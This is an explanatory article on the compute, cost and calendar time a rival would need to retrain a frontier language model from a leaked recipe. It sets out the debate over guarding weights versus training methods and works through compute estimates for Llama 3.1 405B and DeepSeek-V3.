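# Time and compute needed to retrain a frontier AI model from a known recipe

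## What it means to retrain a model from a known recipe

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by having the program predict the next piece of a text, comparing the prediction with the actual text, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model. A recipe is a written description of how the developer trained the model. It covers the architecture (the layers and connections that use the weights), the data mix (how much web text, code, mathematics and so on), the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment) and the order of the training stages. Retraining from a known recipe means following that description on one's own hardware to produce a new set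 of weights.

For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment. A rival who learns the recipe but does not get the weights still has to train the model, so the time and compute this takes matter to anyone trying to keep such models secure.

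### How developers make a model

An example makes the stages easier to picture. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published nearly everything about a family of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters (used here to mean weights).

Developers first gather text, remove duplicates and junk, and count the result in tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes one at a time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimates about four tokens for every three words. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in its main stage, and its training text included about 10 trillion synthetic (software-generated) tokens.

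Developers then choose the main run's hyperparameters by experimenting on miniature models, because the main run is too expensive to repeat. One such hyperparameter is the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments of its weights. The K2 team had planned to use about 67 million tokens, close to what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for an earlier model. It tested a scaled-down version of that batch and one about half as large on small models of three widths, trying nine learning rates for each combination, for a total of 54 runs. The smaller batch lowered the training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts) by 2.7 to 5.1 percent. On text held back from training, the gain was about one percent or less, and at one width the smaller batch did slightly worse. The team still halved the planned batch, and the written recipe records the result of all these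 runs as a single number.

Pretraining follows, and it uses most of the compute. K2's pretraining updated the model's weights 450,000 times, using 34 million tokens each time. A shorter continuation on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text let the model handle longer documents.

Next the developer trains the model by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, for example in a software sandbox or with a search engine. A checker scores the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The K2 team did this separately for five domains, merged the five models into one, and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. RL and training on demonstrations together took 13.3 days.

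Developers test the model throughout the process. Before release, they also check it for safety and adapt it to run fast. Some then offer it over the internet and keep the weights on their own servers. Others, such as the K2 team, publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

Retraining produces a file of the model's parameters. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this file is 758 gigabytes, about two bytes per parameter, and would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte disk.

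The recipe, by contrast, is spread across many places. DeepSeek published much of one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger of the paper's two models has 61 layers, each with 384 specialised sub-networks, six of which process any given token. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text with a peak learning rate of 0.0002. But the paper identifies that text only by kind (mathematics, code, web pages, long documents), and the remaining detail stays inside the company. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a single training recipe can exist as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in its developers' heads.

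### Units for counting the work

The smallest unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third to the result takes two FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run.

An accelerator is a chip that performs huge numbers of these operations in parallel, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No run sustains that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 41 percent utilization for a model with 32 billion parameters, so each H100 did about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.

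A GPU-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. Ettinger and colleagues used a cluster of 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. That is 1.38 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at the $2 an hour they assume. GPU-hours on different chips are not directly comparable. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model in the South Korean government's programme for domestic AI, describes a plan to use 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for about 70 days. That is only 860,000 GPU-hours, but a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so at equal utilization the Korean run involves more arithmetic.

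Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The weights used to process one token are the active parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active. File size grows with total parameters, while training compute grows with active parameters and the number of training tokens, so a model with a very large file can take comparatively little compute to train.

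### The question, and what counts as an answer

Suppose a rival obtains a frontier developer's recipe: the architecture, data mix, hyperparameters and order of the training stages. The recipe describes the training data but doesn't include it, and the rival has no final or intermediate weights. How much hardware, money and calendar time does the rival need to produce an equally capable model?

Equal capability here means that the new model does as well as the original across a broad range of tests, to within the normal difference between two runs of the same recipe. The two model files need not match, and an identical file is nearly impossible to produce.

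Part of the difficulty is chance. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, and both depend on a seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. A rival could copy the seed, but the arithmetic is much harder to reproduce. Computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum affects its last digits. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first pair first, and to 0.6 if it adds the last pair first. An accelerator splits its sums among many parallel units, and the order in which their results are added can vary from one run to the next. *DeepSeek-V4* identifies this as the typical cause of training that does not repeat exactly. Hardware is another source of variation. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small model whose training outsiders can replay step by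 step, even following a recipe faithfully does not produce the same weights on different hardware.

These differences begin in the last digit and grow, because each adjustment builds on all the earlier ones. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of the same configuration that differ only in effects this small produce meaningfully different models, and the retrained model can get individual examples wrong that the original got right.

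The training logs behind *K2-Horizon* show that restarting from the same saved weights can lead to different results. The loss jumped near step 199,555 of the first phase, and the run was resumed ten times from a copy of the weights saved at step 199,500. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538. Five of them failed around there, at slightly different steps, and the sixth did not. The run went back to an earlier saved copy 40 times during pretraining, and anyone who wanted to produce an identical weights file would have to reproduce the effect of every return.

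Developers can make a training run exactly repeatable if they plan for it. The Open-1B team did this with its own software library, though the library's core matrix multiplications ran several times slower than a standard version. DeepSeek built deterministic software for its own training system and reports little loss of speed. A rival who stole such software, the seed and the data in its exact order, and ran the training on matching machines, might in principle reproduce the model's weights file exactly.

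There is little reason to reproduce a model's exact weights, because models with different weights can perform about equally well. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) includes three runs of one recipe for a model with 3 billion parameters, each with different starting weights and data order. Their average test scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein found highly consistent training dynamics, with some outliers, across 45 new training runs on smaller models of 14 to 410 million parameters.

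*Physics of Language Models* (2025), however, reports benchmark accuracies that vary greatly from seed to seed for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even with the data order fixed. This is probably due in part to the noisiness of benchmark scores for weak models. Ettinger and colleagues warn that small models can score at chance on some tasks, and that small differences between them are hard to tell from noise. None of these experiments comes near frontier scale, where runs cost too much to repeat just to measure variation. The closest evidence from larger models is indirect. Four K2-Horizon models, ranging from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with hyperparameters that the team scaled together, and their loss curves had nearly the same shape. (The team normalized the curves so that their endpoints coincide, but this does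 not force the earlier parts to agree.) The recipe seems to determine most of the outcome and the seed rather little, apart from an occasional bad run that a competent team would notice in testing.

Capability is also what security planners worry about. A retrained model that can help its holder break into computer networks can do so even if its weights differ from the original's. An exact copy would give an extra advantage mainly to an attacker who wanted to study the original's particular weaknesses and exploit them in the version customers use.

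### Why the question arises in security

In 2024, RAND chose to concentrate on guarding weights for two reasons. First, the weights combine everything that went into the model, so a thief needs little beyond the chips to run them, while anyone without them has to assemble the data, compute and techniques again. Second, a weights file is comparatively easy to guard because it is very large, it can stay on servers, and most uses don't require anyone to read all of it. A developer can cut a training cluster off from the internet and make it very hard for hundreds of gigabytes to get out.

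The architecture contains far less information, so little that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer".

A developer could try to isolate the people as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that protection against the most capable states would involve banning remote work on the sensitive techniques, restricting travel, and perhaps housing staff on site. They still think it would be extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to isolate this kind of knowledge completely, and the experts they consulted disagreed about whether the most disruptive measures are worthwhile.

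If the recipe leaks but the weights do not, isolating the cluster delays a rival only by the time it needs to retrain the model. A government that relies on this isolation to keep a dangerous capability from a rival has a much stronger reason to put up with the precautions if retraining takes two years than if it takes ten weeks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the gap only qualitatively. They write that a weights file gives "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. The length of the delay is disputed.

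### The parts of the delay

The amount of compute in the original run determines how much computation the rival has to pay for. The run time also depends on the number of chips, though adding chips shortens a run only up to a point. A rival who already owns enough accelerators can start almost at once, while one who does not must first obtain chips, electricity and a building to put them in. The rival also needs know-how that experienced people have but leave out of their documents. For example, when the loss on the K2-Horizon run kept jumping at the same place, the automatic system restarted from the same saved copy more than forty times. Training got past that place only after it was restarted from an earlier copy, a kind of decision the team deliberately leaves to an engineer.

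Some of these parts can overlap, so the total time is less than their sum. A rival can prepare data while waiting for chips, but cannot begin the main training run until enough chips are working.

Olmo 3 is close to the case in which only run time remains. Ettinger and colleagues had their cluster ready and had worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. This took 56 days, about 47 for pretraining and its continuations and about nine for the later stages. The total is not an estimate of how long a rival would need to retrain a frontier model, because the team was using its own recipe and the model was small. Even with a recipe, the team used part of those nine days to run stages several times with different settings, because there is not yet enough theory, especially for RL, to predict which settings will suit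 a given model.

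## Three views on what a leaked recipe gives a rival

People who write about AI security disagree on how much a leaked recipe would help a rival. Some think the weights most need guarding, because whoever takes them can use the model at once. Others think a rival with enough chips would gain at least as much from the recipe, because it could use the same methods in every later model. A third group doubts that a written recipe would do much for anyone who lacks the hardware, data and engineers to follow it. These writers disagree partly about facts and partly because they have different rivals in mind.

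### The case for guarding the weights

RAND's 2024 study compares what two kinds of attacker would still have to supply. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies.

RAND estimates that an attacker without the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would need thousands of GPU-years of compute to retrain it (one GPU-year is one chip working for a year). It cites a rumour that the training text exceeded ten terabytes. The attacker would also need the developer's algorithmic improvements. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

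An attacker with the weights needs only the model's architecture and chips to run it. The attacker might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND estimates that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would buy about 15 trillion tokens of output, roughly as much text as the largest K2-Horizon model trained on in its main stage.

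The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Customers normally use a commercial model through the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off. The developer can do neither with a stolen copy, and it can't get the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept this part of the argument in RAND's later study of algorithmic insights. Under their security scheme, a developer that wants to protect its insights must first protect its weights to a suitable level, partly because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. They think a developer could reasonably secure its weights against most operations by leading state hackers but its insights only to the standard of good industry practice, if it judged that attackers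 were more likely to go after the weights.

RAND adds that developers often scrape their training text from public sources or buy it from commercial sellers, so they have less control over who else gets it than they do over the weights, which belong to the developer alone.

The strength of this argument depends on how hard the prerequisites are to meet. A cost of $78 million would stop a criminal gang, but a government or a large technology company could easily pay it. A training run that needs many GPU-years can also finish quickly on enough chips. If the work divided perfectly, 5,000 GPU-years would take six months on 10,000 chips and 18 days on 100,000. In practice it doesn't divide perfectly, and the delay depends heavily on how far it falls short. RAND's list also describes an attacker who starts with nothing. A rival with the recipe already has the algorithmic improvements, and if it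 already trains large models, it has much of the rest as well.

### The case for guarding the recipe

A weights file gives its holder one model but, by itself, little idea of how to build the next. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on attackers' motives, Banerjee thinks the file reveals the architecture but little else about a developer's research. The exception would be a model trained on the developer's internal documents, since a thief might extract trade secrets from it by asking the right questions.

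Methods stay useful for longer. A rival can use a new way of training, a more efficient architecture or a better way of choosing data in successive generations of models, on whatever hardware it has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and consider some insights more valuable, in some respects, than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and did much to make chatbots usable. A rival that stole the technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to run, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful.

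This argument applies better to insights than to a recipe. A recipe records the settings that worked for one model, but not necessarily why they worked, what else the developer tried, or how to choose settings for a model ten times larger. A rival that copied the K2 team's batch size, for instance, would still have to work out the right one for a different model. To get the full generative advantage, the rival needs the experiments and reasoning as well as the final settings.

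Better methods can also substitute for chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. On that trend, a developer whose methods are *t* months out of date needs 2^(*t*/8) times as much compute for the same result, or 2.8 times as much after one year and eight times after two. A rival two years behind could therefore save seven-eighths of its compute by learning everything it had missed. A real leak would save less, because the estimate covers progress across the whole field, much of which was published, and a leak adds only what the developer had kept secret.

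They use the Chinese company DeepSeek to illustrate how far good methods can make up for a shortage of hardware. By public accounts, its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute and budget. DeepSeek put the compute for V3's final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments, while analysts estimated its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. The two figures measure different things, since servers outlast any one run and do other work. Still, if the final run is such a small part of the cost of building a model, a rival with the recipe avoids much of the expense. The example applies best to a well-equipped rival, because DeepSeek had plenty of servers and its engineers could devise new methods themselves.

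In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI labs need to protect their methods sooner than their weights. In his view, the weights that most need protection are those of a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly any intellectual work that people do, and the theft of GPT-4 would hardly matter. But he says the labs are already developing the key algorithmic secrets, and that in 2024 they could barely keep out amateur hackers. If he is right, a developer that waits a few years, until it has a dangerous model, to tighten its security will do so after its methods have leaked.

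Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, makes the same distinction between weights and algorithmic secrets. It extends RAND's 2024 scale, which has five levels of security for model weights, the highest meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Dean rates the security of weights and secrets separately, and uses the extended scale to forecast the security of the leading American and Chinese AI companies. Worrying about secrets doesn't rule out worrying about weights, since in *AI 2027* itself the Chinese side steals a finished model, one of a series of AI agents that speed up research.

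### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic recently withheld information that falls well short of a recipe, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked inside the company from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of what it saw: measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

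Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. METR writes that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

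Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White repeated that the material could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day under the same heading (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that even a good reason not to publish the material didn't justify withholding it from the committee, which could read it in private.

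Someone who learned how fast a competitor's algorithms were improving, or what was holding its research back, would know better where to look but would still have to find the methods. If Anthropic is right that even this information would speed up other developers, a full recipe should help them considerably more. But Anthropic also calls the material commercially sensitive, and a company has reason to keep such material private even when it would help a competitor only a little, so the redactions don't show how large the benefit would be. Anthropic was also talking about other AI developers, who already have chips and experienced staff, so the redactions are weak evidence of what anyone else could do with the same information.

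METR's main finding also affects the value of stolen weights and recipes. If a developer now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, a rival that spends six months retraining a model falls behind by what used to be a year's progress. Stolen weights go out of date just as quickly. Parts of a recipe may stay useful for longer, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may give one for years.

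### The case that a recipe is not enough

The sceptical view is that an attacker can't turn a leaked recipe into a frontier model without the compute, data and engineers it requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that an attacker without them might instead sell the recipe to someone better equipped, or use a single technique from it to fix a particular weakness.

Compute is the most obvious obstacle. At the same efficiency, a rival with a tenth of the original developer's chips would need about ten times as long to follow the recipe. It could train a smaller model instead, but that model would probably be weaker, and the recipe might not give the right settings for it.

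The data are harder to judge. RAND points out that much of the raw text is on the public web, but a frontier developer processes it heavily before training. A rival without a copy of K2-Horizon's synthetic text, for example, would have to generate it again. A stolen internal recipe would presumably describe the data in more detail than DeepSeek's published account of V4. Even then, the rival would have to rebuild and check the collection, and couldn't be sure that its own filters had kept roughly the same text.

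People who have trained large models also describe work that is hard to write down. The Olmo 3 team had to find some settings by trial and error, and the K2 team lets an engineer decide how to rescue a run that keeps failing.

The K2 account supports the sceptics more than the Olmo 3 account does. The Olmo 3 team's experience shows how hard it is to write a recipe, which is an argument for guarding it, but a rival who had the recipe could simply read the settings. The K2 team's trouble suggests that a recipe still leaves work to do, because a rival's run would fail at different points on its own machines, and the original developer's notes would not cover every case. An experienced team would expect these failures, but a team training its first large model might lose weeks to them.

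A rival might also struggle to get the whole recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that insights range from a tuning trick that can be explained in a few sentences to a training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. A large system is harder to steal than a trick, which can slip out in conversation. As the main defence, they recommend dividing the information among separate groups of staff. At the second-highest of their five levels, no single insider should be able to reach a complete set of insights, so a spy who got a job at the company would come away with only one part. They think most frontier developers may currently meet only the lower levels. Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that strict separation leaves fewer people looking at each research problem, which could slow progress.

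Brundage also mentions that people move between AI companies all the time and take secrets with them. This weakens the sceptical case, because they can also take skills that were never written down. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even weak attackers could readily use human sources, meaning spies, informants and staff who talk too freely. A rival that hires one of the people who wrote the recipe is in a much better position than one that has only the documents.

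### Different rivals in mind

Many of these claims can be true together. A criminal group with the money to rent a few servers could run a stolen model, but it could do nothing with the recipe except sell it. RAND's argument for guarding weights and the sceptics' argument about recipes both fit this group very well. A competing AI company with a large cluster and staff who have trained several big models may already have a model nearly as good as the one it could steal. It lacks whatever makes the other company's next model better, and the methods would be more useful for that than the stolen weights.

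A state with excellent spies and few chips falls somewhere in between. Banerjee gives Russia as an example of a country that lacks the computing infrastructure to compete with OpenAI, even if it stole a model and tried to sell access to it. RAND's framework ranks attackers by their ability to carry out cyber operations, so it doesn't separate this case from the others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same ranking for stolen insights, although they stress that an insight's value depends on who receives it. A country at the top of the ranking could obtain a recipe years before it had the means to follow it.

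People still disagree about how much a leaked recipe would help a well-equipped rival. Protecting the weights alone would delay such a rival only for as long as retraining takes, and people dispute how long that is. Those who would guard the recipe and those who doubt its value also disagree about how much of the original team's skill the rival's own engineers could supply.

Models that help with AI research complicate the choice between weights and recipe. Bot Mutiny reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, perhaps 80 percent. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes its owner's research five times faster, and argues that a lagging country could use a stolen copy to leap ahead. The weights would then help to build every later model, which was supposed to be the special advantage of the recipe. The rival would need chips to run many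 copies of the model and test their ideas, so this again favours a rival that is already well equipped. Even so, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

### The questions that divide the views

Five questions of fact would settle most of what is left.

- How much compute did the original training take? The more it took, the fewer rivals can use the recipe at all, and the stronger the case for concentrating on the weights.
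- How many days would the same training take on a cluster that a rival could realistically use? Even a very rich rival has to wait for some minimum time.
- How soon could a rival without enough chips get them? For such a rival this could easily take longer than the training, and a recipe might be out of date before there was anything to run it on.
- How much know-how passes from one team to another through documents, and how much only through people? Attempts to rebuild models from published recipes offer some evidence, though published recipes leave out things that a thief might find in internal files.
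- How much would the rival gain from stolen weights instead, and how quickly? A thief still needs chips and software to run the model, and it gets a fixed copy of something that the developer will soon improve on. The less the weights give, the less a developer loses by letting the recipe out instead.

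## How to estimate the compute and cost of a training run

Developers of closed models often don't publish how much compute they used, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, as a rival with the recipe would, can estimate it with a single multiplication. Converting that estimate into GPU-hours requires an assumption about how fast the chips run in practice, and converting GPU-hours into dollars requires an assumption about the hourly price of a chip.

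Meta and DeepSeek each published enough detail about a 2024 training run to test the method. Their models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, are well behind today's frontier, but the arithmetic is the same at any scale.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual rule is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived at the six by counting the operations that training performs on each token.

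To make a prediction, the model passes each token through a series of layers. A layer multiplies a list of incoming numbers by a table of weights. Each weight takes two FLOP per token, one to multiply an incoming number and one to add the product to a running total. For example, one table in Llama 3.1 405B turns 16,384 incoming numbers into 53,248 outgoing ones, so it has 872 million weights and takes 1.74 billion FLOP per token. Running a token through the whole model, called a forward pass, takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the model's total number of weights.

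The training software then works backwards through the layers from the prediction error. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on each weight, which shows which way to adjust the weight. It also calculates how the error depends on each of the layer's inputs, which it needs to do the same for the layer before. Each of these two calculations is a multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N FLOP per token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the same three multiplications for each such layer, one forward and two backward. Together they take 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

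Adjusting the weights takes very little compute by comparison, because it happens only once per batch. Llama's batches grew to 16 million tokens, so each weight took part in about 96 million FLOP between adjustments.

For mixture-of-experts models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, counts only the active parameters, because the rest do no arithmetic in the forward or backward pass. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Putting the total into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too much. That figure can't be right, because doing that much arithmetic in the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported would require each chip to run at more than three times its maximum rated speed. All 671 billion parameters still have to fit in the chips' memory, so the total size affects the smallest cluster a rival could use.

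Researchers disagree slightly about what else belongs in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, while the later Chinchilla study counted them. The choice matters for small models, but in Llama 3.1 405B such a table has about 2.1 billion entries, half a percent of the model.

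### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission in pretraining is usually attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the same sequence. These comparisons use no weights, so N doesn't account for them, and their number per token grows with sequence length. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) puts their compute at 6dLS FLOP per token, where d is the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token), L is the number of layers, and S is the sequence length.

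Llama has a width of 16,384 and 126 layers, and was trained mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Comparing tokens with one another adds about 10^11 FLOP per token, or 4 percent, to the 2.4 × 10^12 from the 6N rule. Including the next step, combining information from the compared tokens, doubles the addition to about 8 percent. Nvidia's figure for this model, 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, is 9 percent above 6ND.

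At that length the error is smaller than the uncertainty about utilization, but it grows quickly with longer sequences. At 131,072 tokens, the longest sequence length used to train Llama, even the lower count adds 67 percent to the estimate. Developers limit the extra compute by leaving long sequences until late in pretraining, as Meta did, so it applies to only a small share of the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore the term because they trained most of their models on sequences of only 1,024 tokens.

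Recomputation can also add work. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory. A developer short of memory can discard them and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the total from 6N to 8N operations per token. Meta avoided recomputation on the shorter sequences, and DeepSeek repeated only a few steps that take little compute. By convention, model FLOP utilization counts only the operations the model requires, so recomputation lowers utilization and leaves C unchanged.

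The formula also doesn't fully account for reinforcement learning (RL). During RL, the model generates attempts at about 2N FLOP per token, and the developer then trains on some or all of them at another 6N per token. If the developer discards most of the attempts, generating them can take more compute than training on the rest. An estimate therefore needs both the number of tokens generated and the number trained on, which developers publish less often than the size of the pretraining text. DeepSeek-V3 used so little compute for RL that leaving it out barely changes the estimate. For a model with a large RL stage, 6ND gives only the pretraining compute, which may be well below the total.

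### From FLOP to GPU-hours and dollars

Two more formulas turn compute into hardware time and money:

GPU-hours = C ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The peak speed depends on the chip and the number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in eight. With the shorter format, the chip can do about twice as many operations per second, but it rounds numbers more coarsely. Nvidia gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. At 40 percent utilization in BF16, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 useful FLOP in an hour.

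Utilization is the least certain input. Epoch AI takes 30 to 50 percent as typical of large training runs. The evidence for any such range is thin, since Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models when it studied the growth of training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining by two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They chose a lower range because they assume these companies use the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower connections to other chips. They put the price of a GPU-hour at $1.50 to $3.00.

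Outsiders can also work backwards from the hardware, estimating C by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the duration of the run and an assumed utilization. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that needs no assumption about utilization. The hardware method is more useful for closed models, whose size is secret but whose clusters are sometimes public. Epoch AI treats an estimate as good to within a factor of three when the inputs are known or nearly so, but allows a factor of about 30 when it has to guess the hardware and duration, as it did for GPT-4.

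### A check against Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B has no separate experts, so all 405 billion parameters process every token. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is exactly the figure in the paper. This agreement proves little, because Meta probably used the same formula. GPU-hours are a better test, since a developer gets them from its own records of machine use.

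At 40 percent of the BF16 peak, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP should take about 27 million H100-hours. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million, about 16 percent more. The assumed 40 percent can't fully explain the difference, because the paper reports utilization of 38 to 43 percent across different stages of pretraining, and even 38 percent gives only 28 million hours.

Lost time explains much of the remaining difference. Meta's cluster did useful training for more than 90 percent of the elapsed time and lost the rest to failures, restarts and maintenance. If the loss was close to 10 percent, and the model card counts the idle hours, the prediction rises to nearly 30 million GPU-hours. Meta also trained the model on about 800 billion tokens of longer sequences, apparently in addition to the 15.6 trillion. At 38 percent utilization, this adds 1.4 million GPU-hours, not counting the extra attention compute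 that longer sequences need. The total is then about 31 million GPU-hours.

Meta doesn't break down the 30.84 million hours, so these explanations could contain small errors that cancel out. The total may also include some of the later fine-tuning. Even so, the simple method came within a fifth of the true figure, and a careful estimator could anticipate all the kinds of error involved. Anyone pricing a run should add 10 to 20 percent to the formula's result, or use a utilization of about 35 percent and change nothing else.

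An outsider who knew only Llama's GPU-hours and assumed 40 percent utilization would have estimated 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With Epoch AI's utilization range, the estimate would have been 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### A check against DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 tests the method on a mixture-of-experts model, different chips and a different number format. It used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

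6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of Llama's compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for pretraining. Extending the model to longer documents took another 119,000 hours and all later training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost $5.576 million.

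At 40 percent of the BF16 peak, the formula predicts 2.3 million hours for pretraining. The actual figure is 15 percent higher, almost the same error as for Llama. The estimate is this close partly by luck, because DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in FP8. At 40 percent of Nvidia's FP8 peak, the formula predicts 1.15 million hours, less than half the actual figure.

DeepSeek's chips averaged 343 trillion useful FLOP per second, which is 35 percent of the BF16 peak but only 17 percent of the FP8 peak. Meta's chips, which worked in BF16, averaged nearly the same (341 trillion over all the hours on the model card), so halving the number of bits didn't give DeepSeek any visible advantage in work per chip.

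There are several likely reasons. DeepSeek kept some operations, including attention, in more precise formats because they are sensitive to rounding. Its model also trained with an extra module for predicting further tokens ahead, which adds arithmetic that the 37 billion figure may not include. The greatest handicap was probably communication between chips. A mixture-of-experts model has to send tokens to the chips that hold the right sub-networks, and the H800 has slower links than the H100. According to DeepSeek, moving the data would have taken about as long as the calculations, so its engineers wrote software that did both at once and avoided almost all of the delay.

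A rival who followed the recipe without equivalent software could need up to twice as many GPU-hours. Training in FP8 takes similar skill. DeepSeek found in a preliminary test that the H800's way of adding up FP8 products could produce errors of nearly 2 percent, so it moved the partial sums to more precise parts of the chip at regular intervals. With this and other precautions, FP8 training stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 loss in trials on two smaller models. The formula accounts for a rival's skill only through the utilization that the estimator chooses.

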